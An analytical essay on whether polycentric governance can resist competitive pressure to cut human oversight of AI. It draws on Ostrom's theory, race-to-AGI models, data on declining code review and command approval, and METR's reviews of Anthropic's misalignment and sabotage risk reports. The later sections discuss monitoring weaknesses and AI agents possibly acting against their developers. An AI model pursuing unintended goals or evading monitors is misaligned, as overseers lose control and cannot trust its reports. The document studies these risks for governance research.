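# Whether polycentric governance can withstand competitive pressure to delegate to AI

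## What polycentric governance is and what delegating to AI means

Polycentric governance is governance by many partly independent centres of decision that take account of one another under some shared rules. A governance centre is any body that makes and applies rules for some group, including standards bodies, insurers, auditors and companies as well as states, agencies and courts. Federal countries and many fisheries and river basins are governed this way. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have developed similarly. Many bodies each decide part of how much an AI system may do without a person's consent, and many of them compete with one another for customers, investment or power. A company that lets AI decide without waiting for a person may work faster than a rival that waits, and a government may expect the same advantage for its industry or army. Whether many centres can keep people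 in control under that pressure is an open question. The most directly relevant theory began with local government in the United States.

### From city government to a general theory

*The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) used the term "polycentric political system" for the way the typical American metropolitan area was governed. Counties, cities, special districts, and state and federal agencies each ran part of the area, and their functions overlapped. Reformers in the 1950s thought there were too many governments and wanted to merge them into a single regional one, sometimes called "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued that no one size of government fits all public services, because different services work best at different scales, and that what looked like chaos might be a form of order.

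Elinor Ostrom (2010) quotes their definition in *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture in economics. A region is polycentric if it has "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". It is a *system* only to the extent that those centres take each other into account as competitors, enter contracts and joint undertakings, or can turn to some central mechanism to resolve conflicts. Whether they do has to be observed in each case. A region whose governments ignore one another meets only the formal part of the definition, which is not enough to expect the benefits of a polycentric system.

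This definition includes competition as one of the ways centres adjust to each other. In a footnote, Ostrom and colleagues, who founded the theory, compared local governments to firms in an industry, whose rivalry can regulate itself much as a market does. They added that rivalry and collaboration may also do harm, and may then require some central decision-making for the whole area. They thought the concept applied equally to international affairs.

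In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) returned to the argument of the 1961 paper and set out three conditions for efficient performance. Units of government must match the scale of the effects they deal with, cooperate where joint action benefits them, and have some further arrangement for settling conflicts among them. He also acknowledged that the 1961 paper had passed over the general system of rules within which independent centres adjust to one another, and the means of enforcing it. Enforcement requires that some decision-makers be able to impose sanctions on others. No office in a polycentric system holds the final monopoly of that power, as one does in a monocentric system, so the centres must be able to hold each other to the rules.

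In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues ran an early test of the theory, of a kind that has since become rare, by comparing police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis. Other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Ostrom reported that, across several indicators, no large centralised department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. However, metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few producers ran services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. These findings are evidence for having many centres, but they concern a service whose users live in the district that provides it and can complain or move away when it gets worse. A firm that removes a human check on an AI system may keep the gains while the harm falls on people elsewhere, who have no such recourse.

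### What a polycentric system needs in order to work

*Governing Complexity* (Carlisle, 2018), a dissertation on polycentricity and fisheries, sets out a model that Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby drew from the literature on city government and natural resources. In this model, a system is polycentric if it has multiple, overlapping centres with some autonomy, and if those centres choose to act in ways that take account of others, through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution. A body counts as a centre only if it has considerable independence to make rules in its field. A body that only supplies expertise or money plays a supporting part. Autonomy must also exist in practice. A local body that is formally independent has little autonomy if a ministry steers it through funding and reporting duties. Carlisle and Gruby consider it an open question how much autonomy is enough.

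A system can have both attributes and still work badly, so the model adds seven conditions. Each is necessary, or at least helpful, for one or more of the three advantages that scholars claim for polycentric governance: it adapts better to change, its rules fit local problems better, and its redundancy lowers the risk of system-wide failure.

| Condition | Advantage it mainly supports |
|---|---|
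| Centres use different rules and strategies | Adaptation, fit, lower risk |
| Centres exist at several levels and across political borders | Fit, lower risk |
| The centres' authority reaches as far as the problem does | Fit |
| General rules and norms apply to everyone in the system | Adaptation |
| Centres have ways to deliberate and learn from each other | Adaptation, fit |
| Decision-makers have to answer for what they do | Adaptation |
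| Several formal and informal ways exist to settle conflicts | Adaptation |

Adaptation works by trial. Any particular new rule is likely to fail, but if several centres try different rules and can see how the others fare, they can copy the successes and drop the rest. This requires both variety in the rules and an exchange of information. Fit depends largely on boundaries. Carlisle and Gruby use an example from the 1961 paper, the Californian city of Pasadena, which suffered attacks of smog but whose territory was too small to control the causes. However well Pasadena governed itself, it needed help from its neighbours or some larger authority to control the smog.

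Carlisle and Gruby reproduce an example of Elinor Ostrom's that illustrates the case for redundancy. Suppose every new fishing policy has a one in ten chance of failing. If a single agency governs the whole coast, the chance of failure everywhere is also one in ten. If three independent authorities each govern part of the coast, the chance that all three fail is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that their failures are unrelated, and it covers only the worst outcome. The chance that at least one of the three fails is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. For fish that stay in their own bay, three authorities are still better than one, because a single failure harms only part of the coast. But the harm from some AI systems might start in one place and spread to all the others. In that case the 27 per cent chance is the one that matters, and each further authority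 raises it.

Another kind of redundancy, in which several centres govern the same area, does better against a harm that spreads, because one centre can deal with problems that another misses. In the Maine lobster fishery, local groups of fishers control access and make the day-to-day rules, while state law protects the breeding stock. State regulators have also stepped in when local failures threatened the fishery.

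Having many centres does not guarantee any of these advantages. Carlisle and Gruby cite research on the Pearl River basin in China, where members competed so hard for resources, and had so little incentive to cooperate, that the system lost effectiveness and the ability to adapt. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, several bodies had the same duties in controlling infectious disease, so citizens could not tell which one to blame and each body had reason to leave the work to the others. Carlisle interviewed 103 people as part of fieldwork on the Northern Reef of Palau, where fishery governance had passed from local communities to a mixture of local, state, national and international bodies. Adding the new bodies had weakened local autonomy and traditional authority, and the system did not fully deliver the predicted advantages.

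Carlisle and Gruby built their model for natural resources and do not claim that it applies to anything else. For AI, the seven conditions are therefore things to look for, and nobody has shown that they are sufficient.

### How far the evidence goes

UC Davis' *Polycentric Governance* (2017), an essay by a researcher in the field, describes polycentricity as a concept still searching for a theory. If nearly every real arrangement is polycentric, and polycentric is always good, there is nothing to compare it with. The 1961 paper made a testable claim, that many local governments provide public goods better than one consolidated government, but later researchers stopped making the comparison. The essay also points to decisions in one forum that worsen results in another. The choice of reform would depend on whether these effects are a problem to reduce, an acceptable drawback of opening new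 forums when old ones fail, or a side effect of useful checks on whoever dominates the existing ones.

McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, defines polycentric governance by its structure, process and outcomes, and the outcomes include a stable social order that supports self-government. McGinnis acknowledges that real systems fall short and lists six typical failures: structural inequities, a bias towards small steps, high complexity, structural fissures, failures of coordination and a lack of clarity about values. But if the definition requires success, a system that fails was never fully polycentric, and no failure can count against the theory. Defining polycentric governance by structure and process alone avoids this problem and leaves open whether having many centres of decision-making does any good.

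Better-controlled evidence on why independent parties might restrain themselves comes from laboratory games, though the players were individuals. The later part of Elinor Ostrom's lecture, subtitled *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, reviews games in which players draw on a common resource. Anonymous players who could not communicate overused it. Players who could talk face to face often agreed on a limit and kept to it, and groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the best possible return, after deducting the fines. Ostrom warned against presuming that people will always solve such dilemmas, since many groups have tried and failed. The players also learned the group's total after each round, so they knew when someone had broken the agreement, though not who. Rival AI companies may lack that information.

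In *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 179 empirical articles and examined 112 of them in depth. Nearly a dozen studies found room for experiment and learning, but at least a dozen found higher coordination costs, at least eight found weak accountability, and at least four found opportunities for powerful actors to use the system for private ends. Only 33 studies stated explicit hypotheses, and single case studies predominated, often of cases researchers chose because they were interesting. Baldwin and colleagues could not establish why some systems do well and others badly, which they attribute mainly to researchers saying little about each system's context and how the system changes.

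Most of the studies cover two years or less, which seriously limits what they can show about competitive pressure. A standard that erodes in small steps, as rivals respond to one another, can look sound over any two-year period. The few long studies suggest that the length of the study matters. One compared lobster fisheries over time and found that governance held up better in Maine, where fishers could change the rules in light of results, than in Nova Scotia, where that feedback was weaker. Another found that the governance of Australia's Great Barrier Reef had become less well adapted through small changes that nobody intended.

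### The centres that govern AI

AI governance already has many centres. The European Commission and national authorities enforce the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures share authority over AI, as do several ministries and the Cyberspace Administration in China. Courts decide who is liable for harm. The International Organization for Standardization and its European counterparts write technical standards, while insurers and auditors set their terms for covering or certifying a product. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta make rules for their own models, and the firms and armies that use those models make rules for their own staff. The United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe host international principles and agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit evaluator, test models but cannot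 make binding rules, so in Carlisle and Gruby's terms they play a supporting part. Scholars of international relations call a loose cluster like this a regime complex, and some would prefer a central body.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before. It comes in degrees, which a bank's loan office can illustrate:

- **Advice.** The system scores each application and a loan officer decides.
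- **Approval.** The system drafts each decision, and nothing goes out until the officer signs it.
- **Intervention.** The system sends out decisions by itself while the officer watches and can stop it.
- **Later review.** The officer checks decisions after the system has sent them out, perhaps a sample each month.
- **No review.** Nobody checks.

The list orders cases by how late a person comes in, which is not a measure of human oversight. Human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, stop or reverse what an AI system does, before or soon after it acts. An officer who has ten seconds for each file and approves everything exercises almost no oversight. An officer who reviews last week's refusals may exercise real oversight, because the bank can still reverse a wrong one. A review that late would be useless for money that has already gone to a fraudster, or for an attack on a computer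 network. Competition can therefore weaken oversight without changing any rule, by giving the officer more files to review.

### Structural risk and the test of a system

Some harm from AI comes from people deliberately misusing a system, and some comes from faults in the system itself. Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and relations among many actors. Suppose every bank would like its officers to approve each loan, provided that its rivals do the same. One bank drops the approval step, answers customers in minutes and wins business, so the others follow. All the banks now have less oversight than they wanted, even though no banker meant any harm and no software malfunctioned. Each bank responded reasonably to the competition. Because the problem comes from competition among the banks, a remedy has to change what each can expect of the others.

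A polycentric system therefore withstands the pressure if oversight stays at the level its centres would choose if the choice bound all of them, even though each would gain by going lower. If the banks would drop approval even on those terms, say because the software had proved more reliable than the officers, then less oversight is not a sign of failure. If no centre would gain by cutting oversight, its survival doesn't show that the system can withstand pressure. Officers must also remain able in practice to stop or reverse a decision, whatever the rules require. A system can meet these conditions and still protect people badly, since banks and their regulators may settle on less oversight than borrowers would choose.

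## How competition rewards removing human oversight

The bank that dropped its approval step won customers because it answered them sooner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole economies and states in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of the institutions they depend on even if no AI system rebels, because organisations that keep people in charge would do worse than those that don't.

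### The argument for firms and for states

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at deciding where to invest, how to run a supply chain and how to allocate resources. Training a human expert takes years, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. A person who has to approve each decision then becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the process, and a firm that requires this approval loses much of the benefit of using AI.

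When a firm keeps strict human oversight of its AI, rivals with less oversight can charge less or respond sooner. Customers move to those rivals, and investors prefer businesses that can expand without hiring. The firm can copy its rivals or shrink, and Kulveit and colleagues think strict oversight could eventually make it uncompetitive. Firms end up similar whether or not their managers value oversight, because those that differ go out of business.

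Two other pressures favor removing human oversight. Firms that employ people must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while few equivalent costs apply to AI. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they also have less reason to invest in the skills it requires. This could make oversight hard to restore, since a firm that wanted to bring back human reviewers might find few people still able to judge the work.

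States face pressure from military and economic rivals, as firms do from competitors. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives AI more power. Kulveit and colleagues think the advantages of moving first are especially strong in military affairs, economic planning and diplomacy. They also list two motives that might lead a government to remove people from its decisions even without foreign rivals. AI can make administration cheaper and more consistent, and it can give rulers more control, because a system that works as intended does not take bribes, build its own power base or refuse orders for reasons of conscience.

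Competition selects among states more slowly than among firms, because states that fall behind seldom disappear. But losing a war is worse than losing market share, and no authority above the states can impose a common rule on them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which governments hesitate to adopt measures that could slow their own industry, particularly if they believe others are not adopting comparable ones. Governments can face this pressure even when they are mistaken about their rivals.

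Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that governments, markets and culture will keep each other in check. They answer that these systems can influence each other in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape public policy and public attitudes. They add that the incentive to rely on AI acts on each system separately. A polycentric arrangement needs some centres to have reasons to resist when others give way, and a regulator may lack those reasons if its government fears falling behind.

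Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on reasoning and earlier literature. They do not measure how far firms that keep human oversight have fallen behind their competitors. Whether these firms fall behind at all depends on how much oversight costs, which failures it prevents and who pays when something goes wrong.

### When human review is worth its cost

To illustrate these conditions with invented figures, suppose a lender's AI system decides on applications and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Each uncaught error costs the lender, the applicant and everyone else a total of $1,000. Human review costs $4 per decision and catches 80 per cent of errors.

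Without review, the expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000, or $20 per decision. Review saves society 80 per cent of that, or $16, so after paying $4 for the review, society is $12 better off. The lender, however, bears only part of the loss. If its share is *s*, review saves it $16 × *s*, which exceeds the $4 cost only if *s* is more than 25 per cent. A lender that bears 10 per cent would spend $4 to save $1.60. By dropping review, it gains $2.40 per decision and leaves society $12 worse off.

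A monopolist that bore 10 per cent of the loss would have the same reason to drop review, because the calculation so far does not involve rivals. Competition adds to the pressure in two ways. First, it removes the spare profit that lets a firm act on principle. A monopolist with a comfortable margin can afford the $2.40, but a firm whose rivals have passed that saving on to customers may not be able to for long.

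Second, competition can make a firm drop a review that it would otherwise want. For a lender that bears 40 per cent of the loss, a review that costs $4 per decision saves $6.40. If review also delays its answers, and it loses an average of $3 per decision in profit to faster rivals, the total cost rises to $7 and the lender stops reviewing. Its rivals have the same reason to stop. If all of them reviewed, none would lose business to the others, and each would be $2.40 per decision better off than if none did. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because every lender ends up with less oversight than it would accept under a rule that bound them all. The $3 only moves from one lender to another, so society has as much reason to want review as before, unless customers value faster answers for their own sake.

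If the AI improves until it errs in 0.4 per cent of cases, review averts 0.004 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $3.20, per decision but still costs $4. Review then costs more than it saves even when harm to others is counted, so a lender that bore the whole loss would be right to stop. A firm may therefore drop review because other people bear the harm, or because the system has become reliable enough to make review wasteful. Forcing the firm to keep review corrects the first problem but wastes 80 cents per decision in the second case. The two cases are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because in both the firm is likely to announce that its AI has become very reliable. An outsider would need to know the error rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch and the total loss, and the firm has little reason to measure losses that fall on others.

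Rare catastrophic errors change the result again. Suppose the improved system also makes a $10 million error once in every million decisions, which adds $10 to the expected loss per decision. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of these errors too, review would avert a total of $11.20 in expected losses per decision and would again be worthwhile for society. But a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year has only about a one in ten chance of seeing such an error in that time. Its own records will probably support dropping review, and rivals that dropped it earlier will probably have lower costs and no such errors on record. A lender with only $1 million in assets also could not pay for most of the damage, however strict the law.

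*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar path for a whole company. The amount of work that AI does can grow in step with computing power, but the capacity to verify that work grows more slowly because it depends on scarce human attention and on tools and experience that take time to build. Risk can therefore look manageable for some time and then abruptly pass a safety threshold. Firms also have an incentive to release output faster than they can check that it is reliable.

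### When rivals compete for a single prize

While lenders compete for market share, companies that build the most capable AI may be competing for something closer to a single prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm believes that being first is enormously valuable and that AGI might end in catastrophe ("doom" in the model). Each divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes doom less likely.

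If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together put more into speed, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that each firm shifts its resources towards speed to try to outpace the others. A plausible reason is that a firm's safety work matters most if that firm reaches AGI first, which is less likely with more competitors, while doom harms every firm regardless of which one causes it.

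That shared harm also explains why firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A calculation much cruder than the model shows why. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whichever of two firms builds it if it goes well, but has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a loss of 200 for each firm. Building it is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, even to a firm that is certain to win. But if its rival is going ahead regardless, a firm that stays out expects −80. If it joins with an even chance of winning, it expects half of the 60 from success, less the same 80, or −50. So it joins, although both firms would be better off at zero if neither built AGI. In this calculation, a firm that was sure its rival had stopped would stop too, so the outcome depends on what each firm can expect the other to do. The calculation also holds the risk fixed, whereas in the model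 a more crowded race is more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which firms race towards AGI even though they expect it to be bad for them. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Giving every firm more computing power or money always brings AGI sooner. Above the threshold, it also makes doom more likely once AGI arrives, but below it, firms can put enough of the extra resources into safety to make doom less likely. Limiting resources can therefore backfire in a concentrated market, because firms would have used some of them for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

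The result concerns the number of competitors, so it does not support merging regulators. But AI developers are both competitors and governance centres, so adding more of them increases the variety of rules and, if the model is right, intensifies the race.

Economists disagree about whether more rivals always increase the danger. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, found that the danger arises once there are two competitors and that adding more reduces recklessness. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last, so care by the others may achieve little. Because these results conflict, it is safer to claim that having a rival weakens caution than to claim that any particular number of rivals is best.

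The basic idea already appeared in a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two forces that such models often combine. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is that each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates for everyone. The first corresponds to the $3 of business lost to faster lenders, and the second to the part of the $1,000 that a lender doesn't bear.

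Gan considers three labs during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan takes both figures, for illustration, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. Removing the contest between labs closes over 90 per cent of this gap in risk if it is done before making each lab count the full danger of its speed. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, it closes 69 per cent. The order matters because a lab that counted the full danger would also find winning less attractive. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per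 cent of the gap in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

The contest's share is large partly because of how Gan sets the contest's strength. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower *H* by 0.083. A lab driven only by impatience and neglect of other labs' losses would accept that delay for a reduction of just 0.0075. Gan assumes that the labs refuse it, since they put half of their computing power into capability research, and attributes the difference to the contest. If real labs would race less hard than this, the contest matters less.

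Rivalry can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two evenly matched firms. Both pause while their capabilities are only somewhat beyond what safety research can handle, and both race once the gap is large, so in this model restraint is easiest early on. A race is still possible when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

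All of these models represent safety as spending or as a choice of speed. Keeping a person able to stop an AI system is only one use of that spending, so the models explain why a developer might cut back on oversight, but they are not evidence that any developer has done so.

### What has happened to human review

Software development offers the best measurements so far, because companies keep records of who checked each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of "pull requests" added to the product. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague traditionally reads before it is added. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from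 January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of all pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of human reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while automated tools reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

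The target was for output, and much of what the company gave up to meet it was oversight. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after release both stayed flat. Perhaps automated review caught what people used to catch, or perhaps these measures are too coarse to detect the damage. In the terms of the lender example, the data cannot show whether the company dropped a valuable review or a wasteful one.

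Publicly visible AI projects show a related pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automate most heavily, the rate fell from about 50 per cent before AI coding agents came into use to below 30 per cent. Because their rate was already lower than other contributors', automation explains only part of the difference.

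Human approval of single actions has weakened further. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask users by default before it ran a command. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them altogether. In August 2026 Anthropic made a different mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

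Anthropic also tested how well the old human approvals caught dangerous commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, and those who had already seen 50 or more requests stopped it only about 5 per cent of the time. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may understate how careful people are at work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business users of the automatic mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests.

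Even so, the experiment calls into question the lender example's assumption that reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, review of the original system would avert $2.72 of harm per decision and cost $4, so society would be better off without it. Users of the coding agent did reject 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, which suggests that people exercise judgement when a request is large enough to deserve it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting the agent still provides real oversight as long as users notice problems in time.

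None of these measurements isolates the effect of competition. The technology officer may have feared rivals, wanted to save money or believed in the tools, and a monopolist could have set the same target. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar firms under stronger and weaker competition, or track what firms do after a rival drops a human check. The measurements do support one premise of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that human review becomes a bottleneck as AI produces more, and that organisations and users respond by reviewing less.

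### Whether customers and liability keep people involved

An economist might reply that firms have good reasons to remain careful, because mistakes cost them money, drive away customers and expose them to damages in court. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the related argument that when cheap, unverified output floods a market, the winning products will be those whose quality can be proved. On this view, a firm that invests in checking gains a lasting advantage.

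In the lender example, suppose that of the $1,000 an error costs, the lender loses $150 on the loan and $50 in future business, and pays an average of $100 in compensation. It then bears 30 per cent of the loss, so review saves it $4.80 and is worth the $4 it costs. Without the compensation, the lender's share falls to 20 per cent and the saving to $3.20, so it stops reviewing. A modest amount of liability can therefore determine whether the lender keeps review. If review also loses it $3 of business to faster rivals, however, the lender has to bear about 44 per cent of the loss before it keeps review, and compensation would have to average nearly $240.

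Pressure on firms to keep human oversight is weakest for the harms that most concern the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, applicants whom a lender's AI wrongly refuses may never learn that a person would have accepted them, so they neither sue nor warn others. Customers can reward oversight only if they can tell which firms practise it. Otherwise, a careful firm has to charge more for what looks like the same product.

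Even liability that works perfectly may not preserve human oversight, because it rewards a firm for preventing errors by the cheapest method. Suppose the original lender bears the entire loss and can use an automated check that costs 10 cents per decision and catches 89 per cent of errors. The check cuts the expected loss per decision from $20 to $2.20. Human review that catches 80 per cent of the remaining errors would avert another $1.76 but cost $4, so a fully liable lender would still dismiss its reviewers. That is a good outcome for ordinary errors, but a worse one if the AI and the automated check both miss something a person would have noticed, or if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, many such sensible decisions together leave people without influence.

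The lender could have its reviewers check only the highest-stakes decisions. Reviewing one decision in twenty would cost only 20 cents per decision on average, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers rely on. But the lender would choose which decisions to review, and it would naturally choose those that could cost it the most, which may not be those that could do the most harm to others.

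## Overlapping checks and what makes them fail together

A lender that drops human review may still have to satisfy an auditor, an insurer and a regulator, and any of them might catch errors the lender no longer looks for. Advocates of polycentric governance think this overlap makes the system resilient, because a bad decision causes harm only if every body that could have stopped it fails. Elinor Ostrom's three fishing authorities all failed together only one time in a thousand because their failures were unrelated. Overlapping checks on AI also need their failures to be unrelated, which is harder to achieve than it looks.

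### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose three bodies inspect the same AI systems and each misses 20 per cent of the serious problems. If their misses are independent, so that one body missing a problem doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of the problems, which is eight in every 1,000.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 problems are of a kind that none of the three bodies can see, perhaps because they all rely on the same test. Each body still misses 200 problems, made up of those 100 and one in nine of the other 900. The number that all three miss rises to 100 + 900 × (1/9)³, or about 101. That is 10.1 per cent of the problems, more than twelve times as many as before. Adding a fourth body of the same kind barely helps. The table gives the share of problems that every check misses when each check alone misses 20 per cent.

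| Number of checks | No shared blind spot | 2% of problems in a shared blind spot | 10% of problems in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 10.0% |

Common-cause failure is the engineering term for several checks failing at once because they share a weakness. In 2011 the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant disabled nearly all of the backup generators. Many of them stood in basements near the sea, and adding more generators there would not have helped.

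The inspectors could not find their blind spot by comparing results. Any two would each list 800 problems, with about 711 on both lists. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two such counts by multiplying them and dividing by the overlap, which here gives 800 × 800 / 711, or about 900. The inspectors would conclude that there were 900 problems and that the three of them had missed about one. They would learn of the other hundred only through accidents, or if somebody planted problems of that kind to test them.

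The figure of 0.8 per cent also assumes that any one body can stop a system by itself, and that none works less hard because others are also checking. If two of the three must agree to stop a system, even fully independent bodies let through 10.4 per cent of problems. The health bodies with identical duties in South Africa's Eastern Cape had reason to work less hard because of the overlap. If each of the three relaxed until it missed 60 per cent of problems, together they would miss 21.6 per cent, more than one careful inspector would miss alone.

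### Checkers that rely on the company they check

Outside evaluators of the leading AI developers rely largely on what those developers show them. The non-public evidence in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came from Anthropic's documents, its written answers and interviews with its staff. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not be adequate against a developer that tried to game the review.

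Such a review can still find mistakes. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and had miscounted a response to a staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version. But an evaluator who has only a company's documents can more easily catch bad reasoning in them than notice what they leave out.

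Anthropic claimed in August that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended them to have (misalignment). METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

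Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. But it had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator using the published report would probably have viewed the monitoring more favourably. The company and its reviewer agreed that the risk was low, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be, because the reviewer relied on the company's evidence.

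METR had much closer access for its next assessment. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

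That access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged that AI had sped up research there considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for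 AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing alone does not establish that METR's review prompted the announcement.

The public cannot check METR's conclusion, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

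This reason is credible. Competition gives a company a motive both to cut its own oversight and to hide evidence that a second evaluator would need to test the first one's findings. Redactions seem to have mattered less when the subject was less useful to rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an earlier pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

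The pilot also shows that one evaluator, METR, now examines several leading developers. A gap in its methods could leave the same kind of problem unnoticed at four companies at once.

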